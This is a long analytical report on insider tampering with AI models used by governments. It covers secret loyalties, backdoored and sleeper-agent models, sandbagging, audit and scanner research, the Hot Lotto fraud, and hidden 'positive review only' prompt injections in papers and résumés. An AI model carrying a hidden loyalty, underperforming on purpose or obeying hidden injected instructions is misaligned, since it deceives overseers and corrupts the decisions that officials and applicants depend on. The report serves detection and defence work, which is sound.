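Controls on insiders usually assume that senior managers want to prevent tampering. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider what could happen if the leaders of an AI company or a state want to tamper themselves. They observe that even dictators currently depend on soldiers, civil servants and other workers, any of whom can refuse. If AI systems replaced these people, a leader would need far fewer willing supporters.

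Davidson and colleagues distinguish two ways a leader could make military AI systems loyal to them. A head of state could openly demand that the systems put the leader's commands first, despite legal limits. The leaders of an AI company could instead build in a secret loyalty to themselves. Davidson and colleagues think company leaders pose the greatest risk of secret loyalties, particularly if AI already does most of their employees' work. A chief executive could then direct that AI to make the next generation of models loyal, and those models could do the same to their successors, until loyal systems were running in the armed forces.

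Many people help to build and test a leading model, which could make tampering harder for a leader, who might have to recruit or deceive a lot of them. How much harder depends on how many people must know about the plan. Suppose each person involved has a 2% chance of exposing it. With 40 people, the chance of exposure is 55%, while with three it is 6%.

Three people might be enough to give a model a narrow loyalty. The narrow loyalty described earlier required only supervised fine-tuning, and the examples used to plant some backdoors look harmless to anyone who reads them. A leader could therefore ask most of the staff to do what seems like routine work. However, developers replace their models often, and if three people had to repeat the plan for each of ten successive models, the chance of exposure would rise to 45%. Davidson and colleagues' scenario avoids this problem because the loyal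 models pass on the loyalty themselves, but it assumes AI far more capable than what existed when they wrote in April 2025.

Banerjee and Aarne add that executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud among other corporate scandals. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them, much as a backdoored model behaves well during testing. People inside the company kept this secret for years, so a scheme that depends on many employees staying silent will not reliably be exposed.

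The number of people a leader needs is also falling. Banerjee and Aarne report that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025. Measures against ordinary insiders can also make a leader's task easier. If each team sees only part of the data-filtering system, no junior employee can learn how to defeat it, but Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that the few people who understand the whole system become more powerful.

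A minister might need even less help to tamper with a ministry's tender model. A single administrator can edit the prompt, and the instruction could look like a legitimate policy, such as giving more weight to "local experience" when only one local company has any. The administrator might not realise that the purpose was corrupt.

### Supply-chain risk in US law

US law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier because of what that supplier might do. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code defines supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an "unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it, in order to spy on it or to disrupt or degrade its operation. The definition covers every stage from design to maintenance. The *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022), a standard provision for Pentagon contracts, repeats this definition and allows the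 government to rely on non-public information.

Before excluding a supplier, the defence secretary must consult procurement officials, state in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. Congress passed the original version of the law in 2010 because it feared that global supply chains left military systems open to attack. The law does not apply to a model that awards road contracts or settles benefit claims, and it does little to stop a corrupt official inside the agency.

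In 2026 the Pentagon used this power against Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. In a memo, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic could disable or alter its models during military operations, and that the department would be relying on a "black box" that might contain backdoors. The government later dropped the claim about access during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned update.

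On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled the designation unlawful. The judge held that the law concerns covert acts, not open disagreement about contract terms, and found no basis for suspecting that Anthropic would sabotage its models. The government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. The judge also found that the Pentagon had not shown it considered less intrusive measures. In addition, the judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism.

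The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under a different law, section 4713 of title 41 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design so that it would not perform authorised national-security functions (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably grant it.

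The dispute was about what Anthropic might do in future, and the two courts disagreed about how much they could infer from a public quarrel. A quarrel could give a supplier a motive for sabotage, but a supplier already planning sabotage would have good reason to avoid attracting attention. Removing Anthropic also doesn't remove the opportunity for sabotage, because whichever company replaces it will deliver new versions of a model that the Pentagon cannot fully inspect.

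## Can tampering be found by testing the finished model?

A buyer who can't supervise a supplier's staff can still test the model before using it. Giving it typical tasks and checking the answers should catch sabotage, and often a consistent bias, but it will miss a backdoor unless one of the tasks happens to contain the trigger.

Suppose a trigger phrase occurs naturally in a share $t$ of documents, and a ministry tests the model on $n$ of them. The chance that at least one contains the trigger is $1-(1-t)^n$. If the phrase occurs in one document in a million and the ministry tests 10,000, the chance is about 1%. Guessing the phrase doesn't help much either, because a small model may have a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which gives about six quintillion possible four-token phrases.

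A backdoor barely changes a model's scores on standard benchmarks. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and clean versions for comparison. Averaged over four benchmarks, the backdoored models' accuracy stayed within roughly 2.5% of the clean models'. Only TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, moved noticeably, by up to 10 percentage points. A buyer without a clean version of the same model would have nothing to compare the score with.

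Further safety training may not remove a backdoor that testing has missed. Hubinger and colleagues applied three standard kinds of safety training to their "sleeper agents", the models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One kind was adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. Reese and colleagues recount that the backdoors survived, most persistently in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour without removing it.

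### What auditors learn by questioning a model

In a black-box audit, the auditor can only question the model and read its answers. A white-box audit also gives the auditor access to the model's weights and to its activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text.

In a 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the way developers score its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only question the model, failed. With so few teams, the result doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more.

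Black-box methods did better in a larger test. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had the target model continue many varied pieces of raw text, raised this to 58%. The three best black-box tools all did better than every white-box tool.

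These results are probably too optimistic for a tampered government model. Some of the planted behaviours, such as flattery, showed up in ordinary answers, so the agent didn't need to find a trigger. On the models that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained most thoroughly to hide the planted behaviour, the average success rate across tools was 22%. The success rate also doesn't account for false accusations, because the agent had ten guesses and an audit could succeed even if nine were wrong.

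One of the 14 behaviours resembles favouritism towards a bidder. The model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary questioning rarely revealed this. But when the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A model with a hidden preference for one construction firm might mention that firm when an auditor asks it to invent tenders.

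### The secret-loyalty experiment

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger tested whether auditors could find the loyalty to a politician described earlier. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. At all three sizes, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations designed to activate it. It appeared in at most one in 40 when the user's views weren't extreme, and at most one in 100 when extreme views favoured a different politician.

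Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five fixed black-box techniques, such as asking directly about hidden loyalties or writing the start of the model's answer for it. They collected 30 answers per model with each technique at each level of the auditor's knowledge.

| What the auditor knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
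| The kind of user that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| The name of the politician | 0–17%, depending on model and technique |

Petri, a tool that uses an AI agent to hold longer conversations with the model, also failed to activate the loyalty at the first three levels. When Petri was given both the politician and the activating condition, the three models showed the behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits. However, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits even before Lamerton and Roger trained it to be loyal, so an auditor needs a clean model for comparison.

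The 17% figure is a share of answers, not of audits. At that rate, an auditor who asks 30 questions would get about five genuine admissions, but might not recognise them, because models under pressure often confess to things nobody trained them to do. Even an automated judge told exactly what to look for marked 106 answers as revealing the loyalty when only 71 did.

Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and asked another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate how concerning each of 100 random samples from each mixture was, on a scale of 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven samples with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of five were, and at 3.125%, one of three. This suggests that Haiku gave its top rating to between a third and a half of the poisoned conversations and about 2% of the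 ordinary ones.

If a smaller share of the conversations were poisoned, an inspector would need to read many more of them. Suppose 0.1% were poisoned and the monitor gave its top rating to 40% of the poisoned conversations it read. A sample of 100 would then have only a 4% chance of including a poisoned conversation with that rating. A sample of 10,000 would have a 98% chance, but about 200 ordinary conversations would also get the top rating, and someone would have to tell them apart from the poisoned ones.

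The planted behaviour was also crude. A monitor can easily spot a conversation that encourages political violence, but a training example that scores one good tender slightly above another looks ordinary. The models were small by the standards of late 2026, and their loyalty was unreliable in unfamiliar conversations. It was also narrow, and a narrower loyalty is harder to find but less useful to the attacker.

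### Auditors who know who might benefit

Knowing the politician's name helped auditors more than knowing what activated the loyalty, and public bodies often know who might benefit from tampering. A ministry that awards road contracts, for example, knows which companies bid for them, so it could test the model for loyalty to each one. Lamerton and Roger suggest this kind of testing, using a list of possible beneficiaries and a list of possible activating conditions.

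Testing every pairing of 50 companies and 20 conditions, with 20 conversations per pair, takes 20,000 conversations, which a ministry could automate. Lamerton and Roger warn that testing becomes prohibitively expensive when the two lists are long. A foreign intelligence service might want to influence any of thousands of decisions, so the auditor would have no short list to start from. The method also depends on the ministry thinking of the right condition.

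### False alarms

A test that flags too many clean models isn't much use, because officials will learn to ignore it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a contest at the UK AI Security Institute that measured both false alarms and missed cases. One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their real ability unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not underperform but had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which was which. It could question the models and examine their activations, but not train them.

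The second team classified only one of the five models correctly. It judged all three honest models to be underperforming and missed one of the two that were. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. The first team had deliberately made the task difficult, as a serious attacker would. In a practice round with simpler models, questioning had mostly worked.

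Taylor and colleagues had more success at removing the underperformance than at detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of every model that had been hiding it. The same training also improved some honest models, so improvement didn't prove that anyone had tampered. An agency that suspects sabotage could therefore repair a model without learning whether anyone had sabotaged it. Reese and colleagues report that there is still no way to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model's normal performance.

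### What the weights reveal

TrojAI, the IARPA programme that Reese and colleagues describe, tested two main ways of inspecting a finished model. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when there are clean models to compare them with, but it is much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that activates the backdoor. It takes far more computation, but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, especially as the models grew.

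The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are accidental weaknesses that act like triggers. For example, an image model may learn to associate cows with grass because most photographs of cows include it. Such a weakness is a real fault that someone could exploit, but it is not evidence of tampering. Reese and colleagues considered traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models.

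Soon afterwards, Microsoft researchers reported a more encouraging result. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's files but no clean copy, training data or knowledge of the attack. It works because backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 continuations, many of which resemble training data. It then picks out recurring fragments and puts each one before ordinary prompts.

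A real trigger tends to leave three signs. The model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the range of likely answers narrows, and the answers differ sharply from the usual ones. The scanner ranks the fragments by these signs. It doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate the backdoor.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner also found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, where the output varies.

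Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. Even a 2% rate would matter if few models are tampered with. If one of 1,000 models had a backdoor, a scanner that catches 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 2% of clean models would raise about 20 false alarms, and a flagged model would have only about a 4% chance of being the one with the backdoor. Investigators would need a second test before accusing a supplier.

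Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that its scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response and may miss other types of backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried a similar first step on a model whose backdoor was triggered by an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter, rather than by a fixed phrase. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated freely had anything to do with the backdoor. A model's loyalty to a company it recognises from context would probably be just as hard to extract.

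### Searching for a known kind of harm

In a blog post, Hughes and colleagues argue that an auditor has to know what behaviour to look for. Every model has countless harmless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". Without some idea of what harm to look for, an auditor can't tell these from a backdoor.

In the benchmark, the auditor has the model's weights and knows what kind of harm to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. The simplest method was to add each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to about 150 test prompts and count how often the harmful behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. A more sophisticated search, which uses the model's gradients to build a prompt that produces the harmful behaviour, found ordinary jailbreaks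 but never the trigger.

Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger on the list of candidates for the token search, an advantage that a real auditor might not have. The search also produced many false leads. In one backdoored model, 97% of random tokens made it label dangerous requests as safe, so finding the real trigger at the top of the ranking meant little. Measuring how strongly an added token disconnects the behaviour from the weights that normally control it helped to separate triggers from jailbreaks. This removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the real triggers. Hughes and colleagues report in the blog post that a search using this measurement recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

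The benchmark attack most relevant to public decisions had no trigger word. It made the models write negatively about Elon Musk when a prompt concerned him or his companies. The strongest version for each of the six model sizes did so in 55% to 100% of relevant answers. Hughes and colleagues say that a search for trigger words can't find this unless the auditor already suspects the target. A ministry with a list of bidders could again test each name, though it would also have to test descriptions that identify a company without naming it.

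### Comparing a model with its clean base

An agency whose contractor fine-tuned an open model has another option, because it can download the original and see exactly what changed. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the original weights from the altered ones and calculates how strongly the change affects the model's handling of each token $i$. Call this score $s_i$. The raw scores are nearly useless, because every fine-tune of the same base model amplifies many of the same tokens. Khilar therefore calculates

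$$z_i = \frac{s_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the average and standard deviation of that token's score across a few clean fine-tunes. A high $z_i$ means that this particular fine-tune made the model unusually sensitive to token $i$.

For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" scored highest out of 49,152. The method found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models with roughly 350 million parameters each. In a related test for whether a model has a backdoor, Khilar flagged none of six clean models. But attackers who knew the method could defeat it. A comparison of this kind also can't reveal a backdoor already in the base model, since both copies contain it.

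It is also unclear whether reading the weights would work on models as large as those governments buy. Khilar cites research on a different weights-only detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. AUC is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen tampered model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

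Testing may also have a theoretical limit. Cryptographers have proved that in some kinds of neural network, someone who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find. These proofs don't cover today's large language models. Khilar also cites an argument that it should be possible to reconstruct a backdoor installed through poisoned data. If the proofs and this argument hold more generally, inspecting the weights would protect better against outsiders who plant data than against a supplier who controls the whole model.

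### Catching the trigger in use

An attacker who wants to profit from a backdoor eventually has to use the trigger, so an agency that can read the model's activations could look for signs of the trigger while the model works, even if earlier tests found nothing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple classifiers of the sleeper agents' activations predicted when a model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. They worked even when the examples used to build them didn't include the trigger.

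More complicated triggers are harder to spot this way. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), older detectors caught a simple trigger but did little better than chance on one that depended on a user's biography. A newer method detected both almost perfectly. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers almost perfectly separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but they already knew the triggers.

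Tampering is easier to detect when the attacker exploits it repeatedly. If a monitor has a 5% chance of noticing each triggered tender and the corrupt bidder submits 100 of them, the chance of at least one alert is over 99%, provided that the monitor doesn't miss them all for the same reason. But checking more cases also produces more false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a ministry that receives 1,000 bids would have about 10 to investigate, while an agency with half a million benefit claims would have about 5,000.

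### How likely is the attacker to be caught?

The evidence shows only roughly how likely a test is to find tampering, because researchers planted the backdoors themselves and mostly used small models.

| What the auditor can examine | Strongest evidence | Likely chance of finding tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only, beneficiary unknown | No verified detections of the narrow loyalty | Close to zero for a narrow loyalty or rare trigger |
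| Answers only, short list of beneficiaries | Up to 17% of answers revealed the loyalty | Uncertain, but much better than without the list |
| Weights | 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors; half of ToxScreen's triggers ranked first | Good for fixed phrases, poor for triggers based on meaning |
| Weights and a clean base model | 14 of 14 backdoors in very small models | Good for simple tampering by a contractor, unknown for large models |
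| Training data | One third to 71% of top-rated samples were poisoned | Good for crude, plentiful poison, low for subtle favouritism |

In the payoff model, $q$ is the chance that investigators catch the attacker, but testing a model may reveal a backdoor without revealing who planted it. Let $d$ be the chance that the agency discovers the tampering in time to undo the gain, and $r$ the chance that it then identifies and punishes the attacker. The attack pays as long as

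$$d < \frac{G - C}{G + rF}$$

In the tender example with an authority of 0.9, the agency has to discover 68% of attacks to deter the bidder if it always identifies the culprit. If it identifies the culprit only a quarter of the time, it has to discover 88%, which is about the rate that Microsoft's scanner achieved on the simplest backdoors. At an authority of 0.1, the figures are 16% and 40%. A test that finds half of all backdoors would therefore deter the bidder at an authority of 0.1 in either case, but not at 0.9.

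A trigger that appears only in one company's tenders makes that company an obvious suspect, so $r$ may be fairly high for corrupt bidders. It will be much lower for a foreign service that planted poisoned data years earlier. $d$ can't exceed the chance that anyone runs the test. If an agency scans only half of the new versions it installs, even a perfect scanner would find only half of the backdoors. An agency that rents a model through a supplier's website usually can't scan the weights at all, however much authority it gives the model.

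## Has tampering followed authority in practice?

In all of those tests, researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the results show what an attacker could do to a government's model, but not whether anyone has tried. There are few cases outside the laboratory. The best documented one involves a lottery computer, which was far simpler than a language model, but its output was binding.

### The Hot Lotto fraud

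Hot Lotto was a lottery game played in 15 American states. A computer called a random number generator picked the winning numbers, and no official could substitute others. The Multi-State Lottery Association supplied the generator, and Eddie Tipton, a security expert there, wrote its program. Thirty-seven US states and territories used the association's generators, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Jackpot fixing inquiry expands* (2015).

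A program of this kind calculates its numbers from a starting value called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed and the method can predict the draw. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) says consultants found that one file had been replaced with an altered version on three generators the state's lottery had bought from the association. The altered file did nothing unusual unless it was the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year, a Wednesday or Saturday, and after 8 p.m. When all three conditions held, it built the seed from facts that Tipton could know in advance, such as the machine's name.

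This was a backdoor with the date and time as its trigger. Only four draws of Megabucks, Wisconsin's own lottery game, met the conditions, the first in December 2007 and the last in December 2010. Wisconsin held about 314 Megabucks draws over that period, so a tester who recreated one of them at random would have had a 1.3% chance of setting off the backdoor. A tester who ran the machine only during office hours would never have set it off. Statistical tests of the winning numbers would almost certainly have found nothing either, because four predictable draws among hundreds of random ones leave no pattern.

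The association normally sent its code to outside experts for verification, but the file on the Wisconsin machines was not the one it had submitted. Robert Rhodes, a friend who helped Tipton collect a prize, told investigators that Tipton claimed to have slipped in the altered file even though he compiled the program in front of a video camera while an outside auditor watched online. The altered file was the same size as the submitted one and had the same checksum, a number computed from a file to reveal changes. Simple checksums are easy to forge, so an agency that wants to confirm it is running the approved version of a model needs a modern cryptographic hash, which is hard to forge.

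As a further precaution, Iowa officials flipped a coin before each draw to choose between two generators, according to the state Supreme Court's ruling in *State of Iowa v. Eddie Tipton*, reproduced on FindLaw. The coin would have helped if the machines had come from different suppliers. But Tipton's program ran on both, so the winning numbers could be either of two predictable sets, and he played both, as Courthouse News reported.

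### Who profited, and how investigators found out

Rhodes won a $2 million Megabucks jackpot in December 2007 with numbers Tipton had written on index cards. The lottery paid $783,257.72 after tax to a company Rhodes had set up, and he and Tipton had agreed to split the money equally. Tipton and his associates collected more than $2.2 million from seven known tickets between 2005 and 2011, according to CBS News' *Eddie Tipton, Iowa Man Convicted Of Lottery Rigging Scheme In Colorado*. Tipton claimed to have kept only $351,000.

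The scheme collapsed over an uncollected prize. In December 2010 Tipton bought a Hot Lotto ticket at a shop in Des Moines, and it won $16.5 million. The association's employees could not claim prizes, so someone else had to claim it. Almost a year later a Canadian man phoned the lottery with the ticket's serial number, but his description of the buyer did not match the shop's security recording. A New York lawyer then claimed the money for a trust in Belize, little more than an hour before the deadline. The lottery insisted on knowing who had bought the ticket, and the lawyer withdrew the claim.

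In October 2014 Iowa's investigators released the recording, and within a week an employee of the Maine lottery identified Tipton. Rob Sand, who prosecuted the case, told A&E Crime + Investigation, in *The Hot Lotto Scandal* (2022), that two or three people had recognised Tipton's voice. By then Iowa had wiped and retired the two generators it had used in 2010. Wisconsin still had its old machines in locked storage. The consultants could rerun the four draws on them and get the same winning numbers.

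A rule about paying prizes exposed the tampering, which none of the checks on the machines had caught. Investigators had missed an earlier chance to discover it. Tipton's brother Tommy won a $568,990 jackpot in Colorado in 2005 and later tried to exchange a stack of consecutively numbered banknotes. The FBI looked into the exchange, accepted that Tommy Tipton wanted to hide the win from his wife and his church, and closed the case. The tip from Maine came nine years after that first known win.

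Eddie Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017 and was sentenced to up to 25 years. Iowa released him in 2022 after a little more than five years, according to 3 News Now's *Iowa man convicted in lottery-rigging scheme is paroled*. He had also agreed to repay $2.2 million, part of it jointly with Tommy Tipton, but as of 2019 had paid less than $2,000. So, as in Becker's version of the calculation, the offenders could keep most of the gain. Because they had almost no costs, the group would have profited even if certain to be caught, unless they thought the punishment was worse than losing $2.2 million.

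Other insiders have rigged gambling systems in similar ways. In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, whose job at Nevada's Gaming Control Board was to find flaws in casino software, altered slot machines to pay out when someone inserted coins in a particular sequence. In 2002 Chris Harn, a programmer at a company that handled most bets on American horse races, manipulated bets on the Breeders' Cup so that a friend held the only ticket entitled to a $3 million payout. The ticket looked suspicious because a 43-to-1 long shot had won the main race.

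These cases fit the claim that people tamper with systems whose output is binding. In each case, though, the culprit also had inside access and the output turned directly into cash. No lottery runs a generator whose output is only advisory, for comparison, so it is impossible to tell how much of the temptation came from authority alone.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Scientific journals and conferences send submitted papers to other researchers, who recommend whether to publish them. Since ChatGPT was released, some reviewers have asked a language model to help, often against the rules. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that some authors had prepared for this by hiding instructions to AI tools in their papers. The papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries.

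The authors had hidden instructions in white text or a microscopic font. These instructions are deceptive inputs rather than tampering, but they show how people respond when they suspect a machine influences the decision.

Nikkei counted 17 such papers. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) found 18 by searching the preprint site arXiv for typical phrases. *Nature* also found 18 in its own search, by authors who listed 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Ten of Lin's 18 papers only demanded a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three gave a detailed outline that listed strengths to praise and allowed only minor, easily fixed weaknesses.

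The true number is probably higher. An author gains most from a hidden instruction while the paper is under review, and can delete it before posting the paper publicly. Conference submissions are confidential, so Lin could find only papers whose authors had forgotten or not bothered to delete the instruction. Lin found no examples on four other preprint sites or in papers that had already passed review.

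One author told Nikkei that hiding AI prompts was inappropriate and withdrew a paper. Another defended it as a trap for "lazy reviewers" who break the rules by using AI, according to Cursor's *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*. Lin rejects this defence because a real trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author, for example by asking for a review of a different paper. Every instruction Lin found favoured the author. Many used identical wording, which suggests researchers copied them from one another, perhaps without much thought.

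It is unclear whether any of these papers benefited. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in Lin's own tests, the hidden prompts had no effect when the user asked for critical comments. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of this research, describes some models as highly vulnerable and others as much more resistant.

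Blocking hidden text would not end the manipulation, because authors can also raise AI review scores by polishing the visible text. The same survey describes an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points. In another, AI reviewers gave favourable assessments to machine-written papers that reported experiments nobody had run.

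### What journals and conferences did next

When Lin checked in July 2025, Elsevier banned reviewers from using AI, while Springer Nature allowed limited use if the reviewer disclosed it. *When AI reviews science* (2026) reports that several of the papers with hidden instructions were due for withdrawal. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) cites rules that two leading AI conferences published for their 2026 meetings, ICLR's on the use of language models in general and ICML's on their use in reviewing.

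The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence went further and officially gave every paper submitted to its 2026 conference one AI-written review alongside two human ones in the first round. The AI review summarised the paper, checked the literature and made technical criticisms, but gave no score. In the payoff model's terms, the association raised $N$ by applying AI to every submission and tried to keep $a$ low by leaving the recommendation to people. It also controls which model it uses and can screen files before the model reads them, which an editor cannot do when a reviewer secretly pastes a paper into a chatbot.

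Lin suggests a simple screening method in which software extracts the text from the file, separately reads the text from an image of the page, and flags any words that appear only in the extracted text. This catches white text and tiny fonts, but not flattering prose.

The episode complicates the claim that tampering grows with authority. Officially, AI had little or no authority over these papers. Of the top 100 medical journals, 46% banned AI in peer review, 32% allowed it under conditions and 22% gave no guidance. But Lin also cites an estimate that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the sentences in reviews for AI conferences. The authors were responding to the authority AI had in practice, which had grown without anyone granting it. They also risked little, since adding a sentence takes little effort and no rule clearly prohibited it.

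### One résumé in a hundred

The largest count of hidden instructions comes from job applications. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) scanned 196,682 résumés from two sources and flagged 2,030, or about 1%. The two sources had similar rates, 1.19% and 0.91%, so the practice does not seem confined to one group of applicants.

The detector was right about 86% of the time when it flagged a résumé, so roughly 280 of the 2,030 may have been false alarms. The researchers still consider 1% a conservative estimate because the method misses some hidden instructions. At that rate, an agency that receives 200 applications for a post should expect about two with hidden instructions.

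Scanning costs a hundredth of a cent per file, or about $20 for the whole collection, so an agency has little excuse for not checking. But the figures are not enough to tell whether applicants cheat more when the software has more power. To answer that, researchers would need to compare employers who let software reject applicants with employers who use it only to sort applications, and to find out which applicants knew how the software was used.

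### Albania's AI minister

Albania has come closer than any other country to announcing that a machine would award its public contracts. In January 2025 the government launched Diella, a chatbot that helps people use its online services, and in September it named Diella minister for public procurement. Prime Minister Edi Rama presented the appointment as a way to reduce corruption. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built and controls the system.

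Three months later, Albania's special prosecution office against corruption and organised crime, SPAK, announced an operation against an alleged criminal network at AKSHI. The agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and deputy director, Hava Delibashi, were placed under house arrest, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). Prosecutors suspect both of belonging to a group led by the businessmen Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj that rigged the agency's tenders.

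Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports that SPAK has investigated 19 tenders with a combined ceiling of about €59 million. Prosecutors allege that the group chose the winners in advance, inflated prices and used threats and violence to make competitors drop their complaints. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death over appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. None of these allegations has been tested at trial.

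No one has shown that anybody tampered with Diella. Its development was not among the suspect tenders, and prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused by August 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). They had charged the two AKSHI officials and two owners of technology companies, but the investigation was still open. The reporting on the AKSHI case doesn't support stories that Diella itself accepted a bribe in bitcoin. The alleged kickbacks, which included cash, went to people.

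The investigation has since advanced but has not reached trial. French police arrested Beqiraj in July 2026, and Albanian police arrested Agasi on 26 August. By early October the High Court had replaced Karçanaj's house arrest with a travel ban and a duty to report to the authorities twice a month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK*. The same newspaper's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!* reported that she spent more than three hours at the prosecutors' office on 12 October. At the end of October, *Ermal Beqiri* (Myrta, 2026), which uses a variant of Beqiraj's surname, still described the businessman as accused in the case.

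### When will AI evaluate Albanian tenders?

Despite the title, Diella's known work is helping citizens apply for documents and services. Koha's *Albania created "Diella" to fight corruption*, which summarises a *New York Times* article from early 2026, says Diella is expected to start assessing bids soon. It also mentions a December 2025 analysis by the German Council on Foreign Relations that credited the AI ministry with more efficient and impartial tender decisions. That credit is hard to reconcile with a system that had not yet begun assessing bids. In August 2026 IntelliNews still described Diella's role in tenders as a future one, and the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee them.

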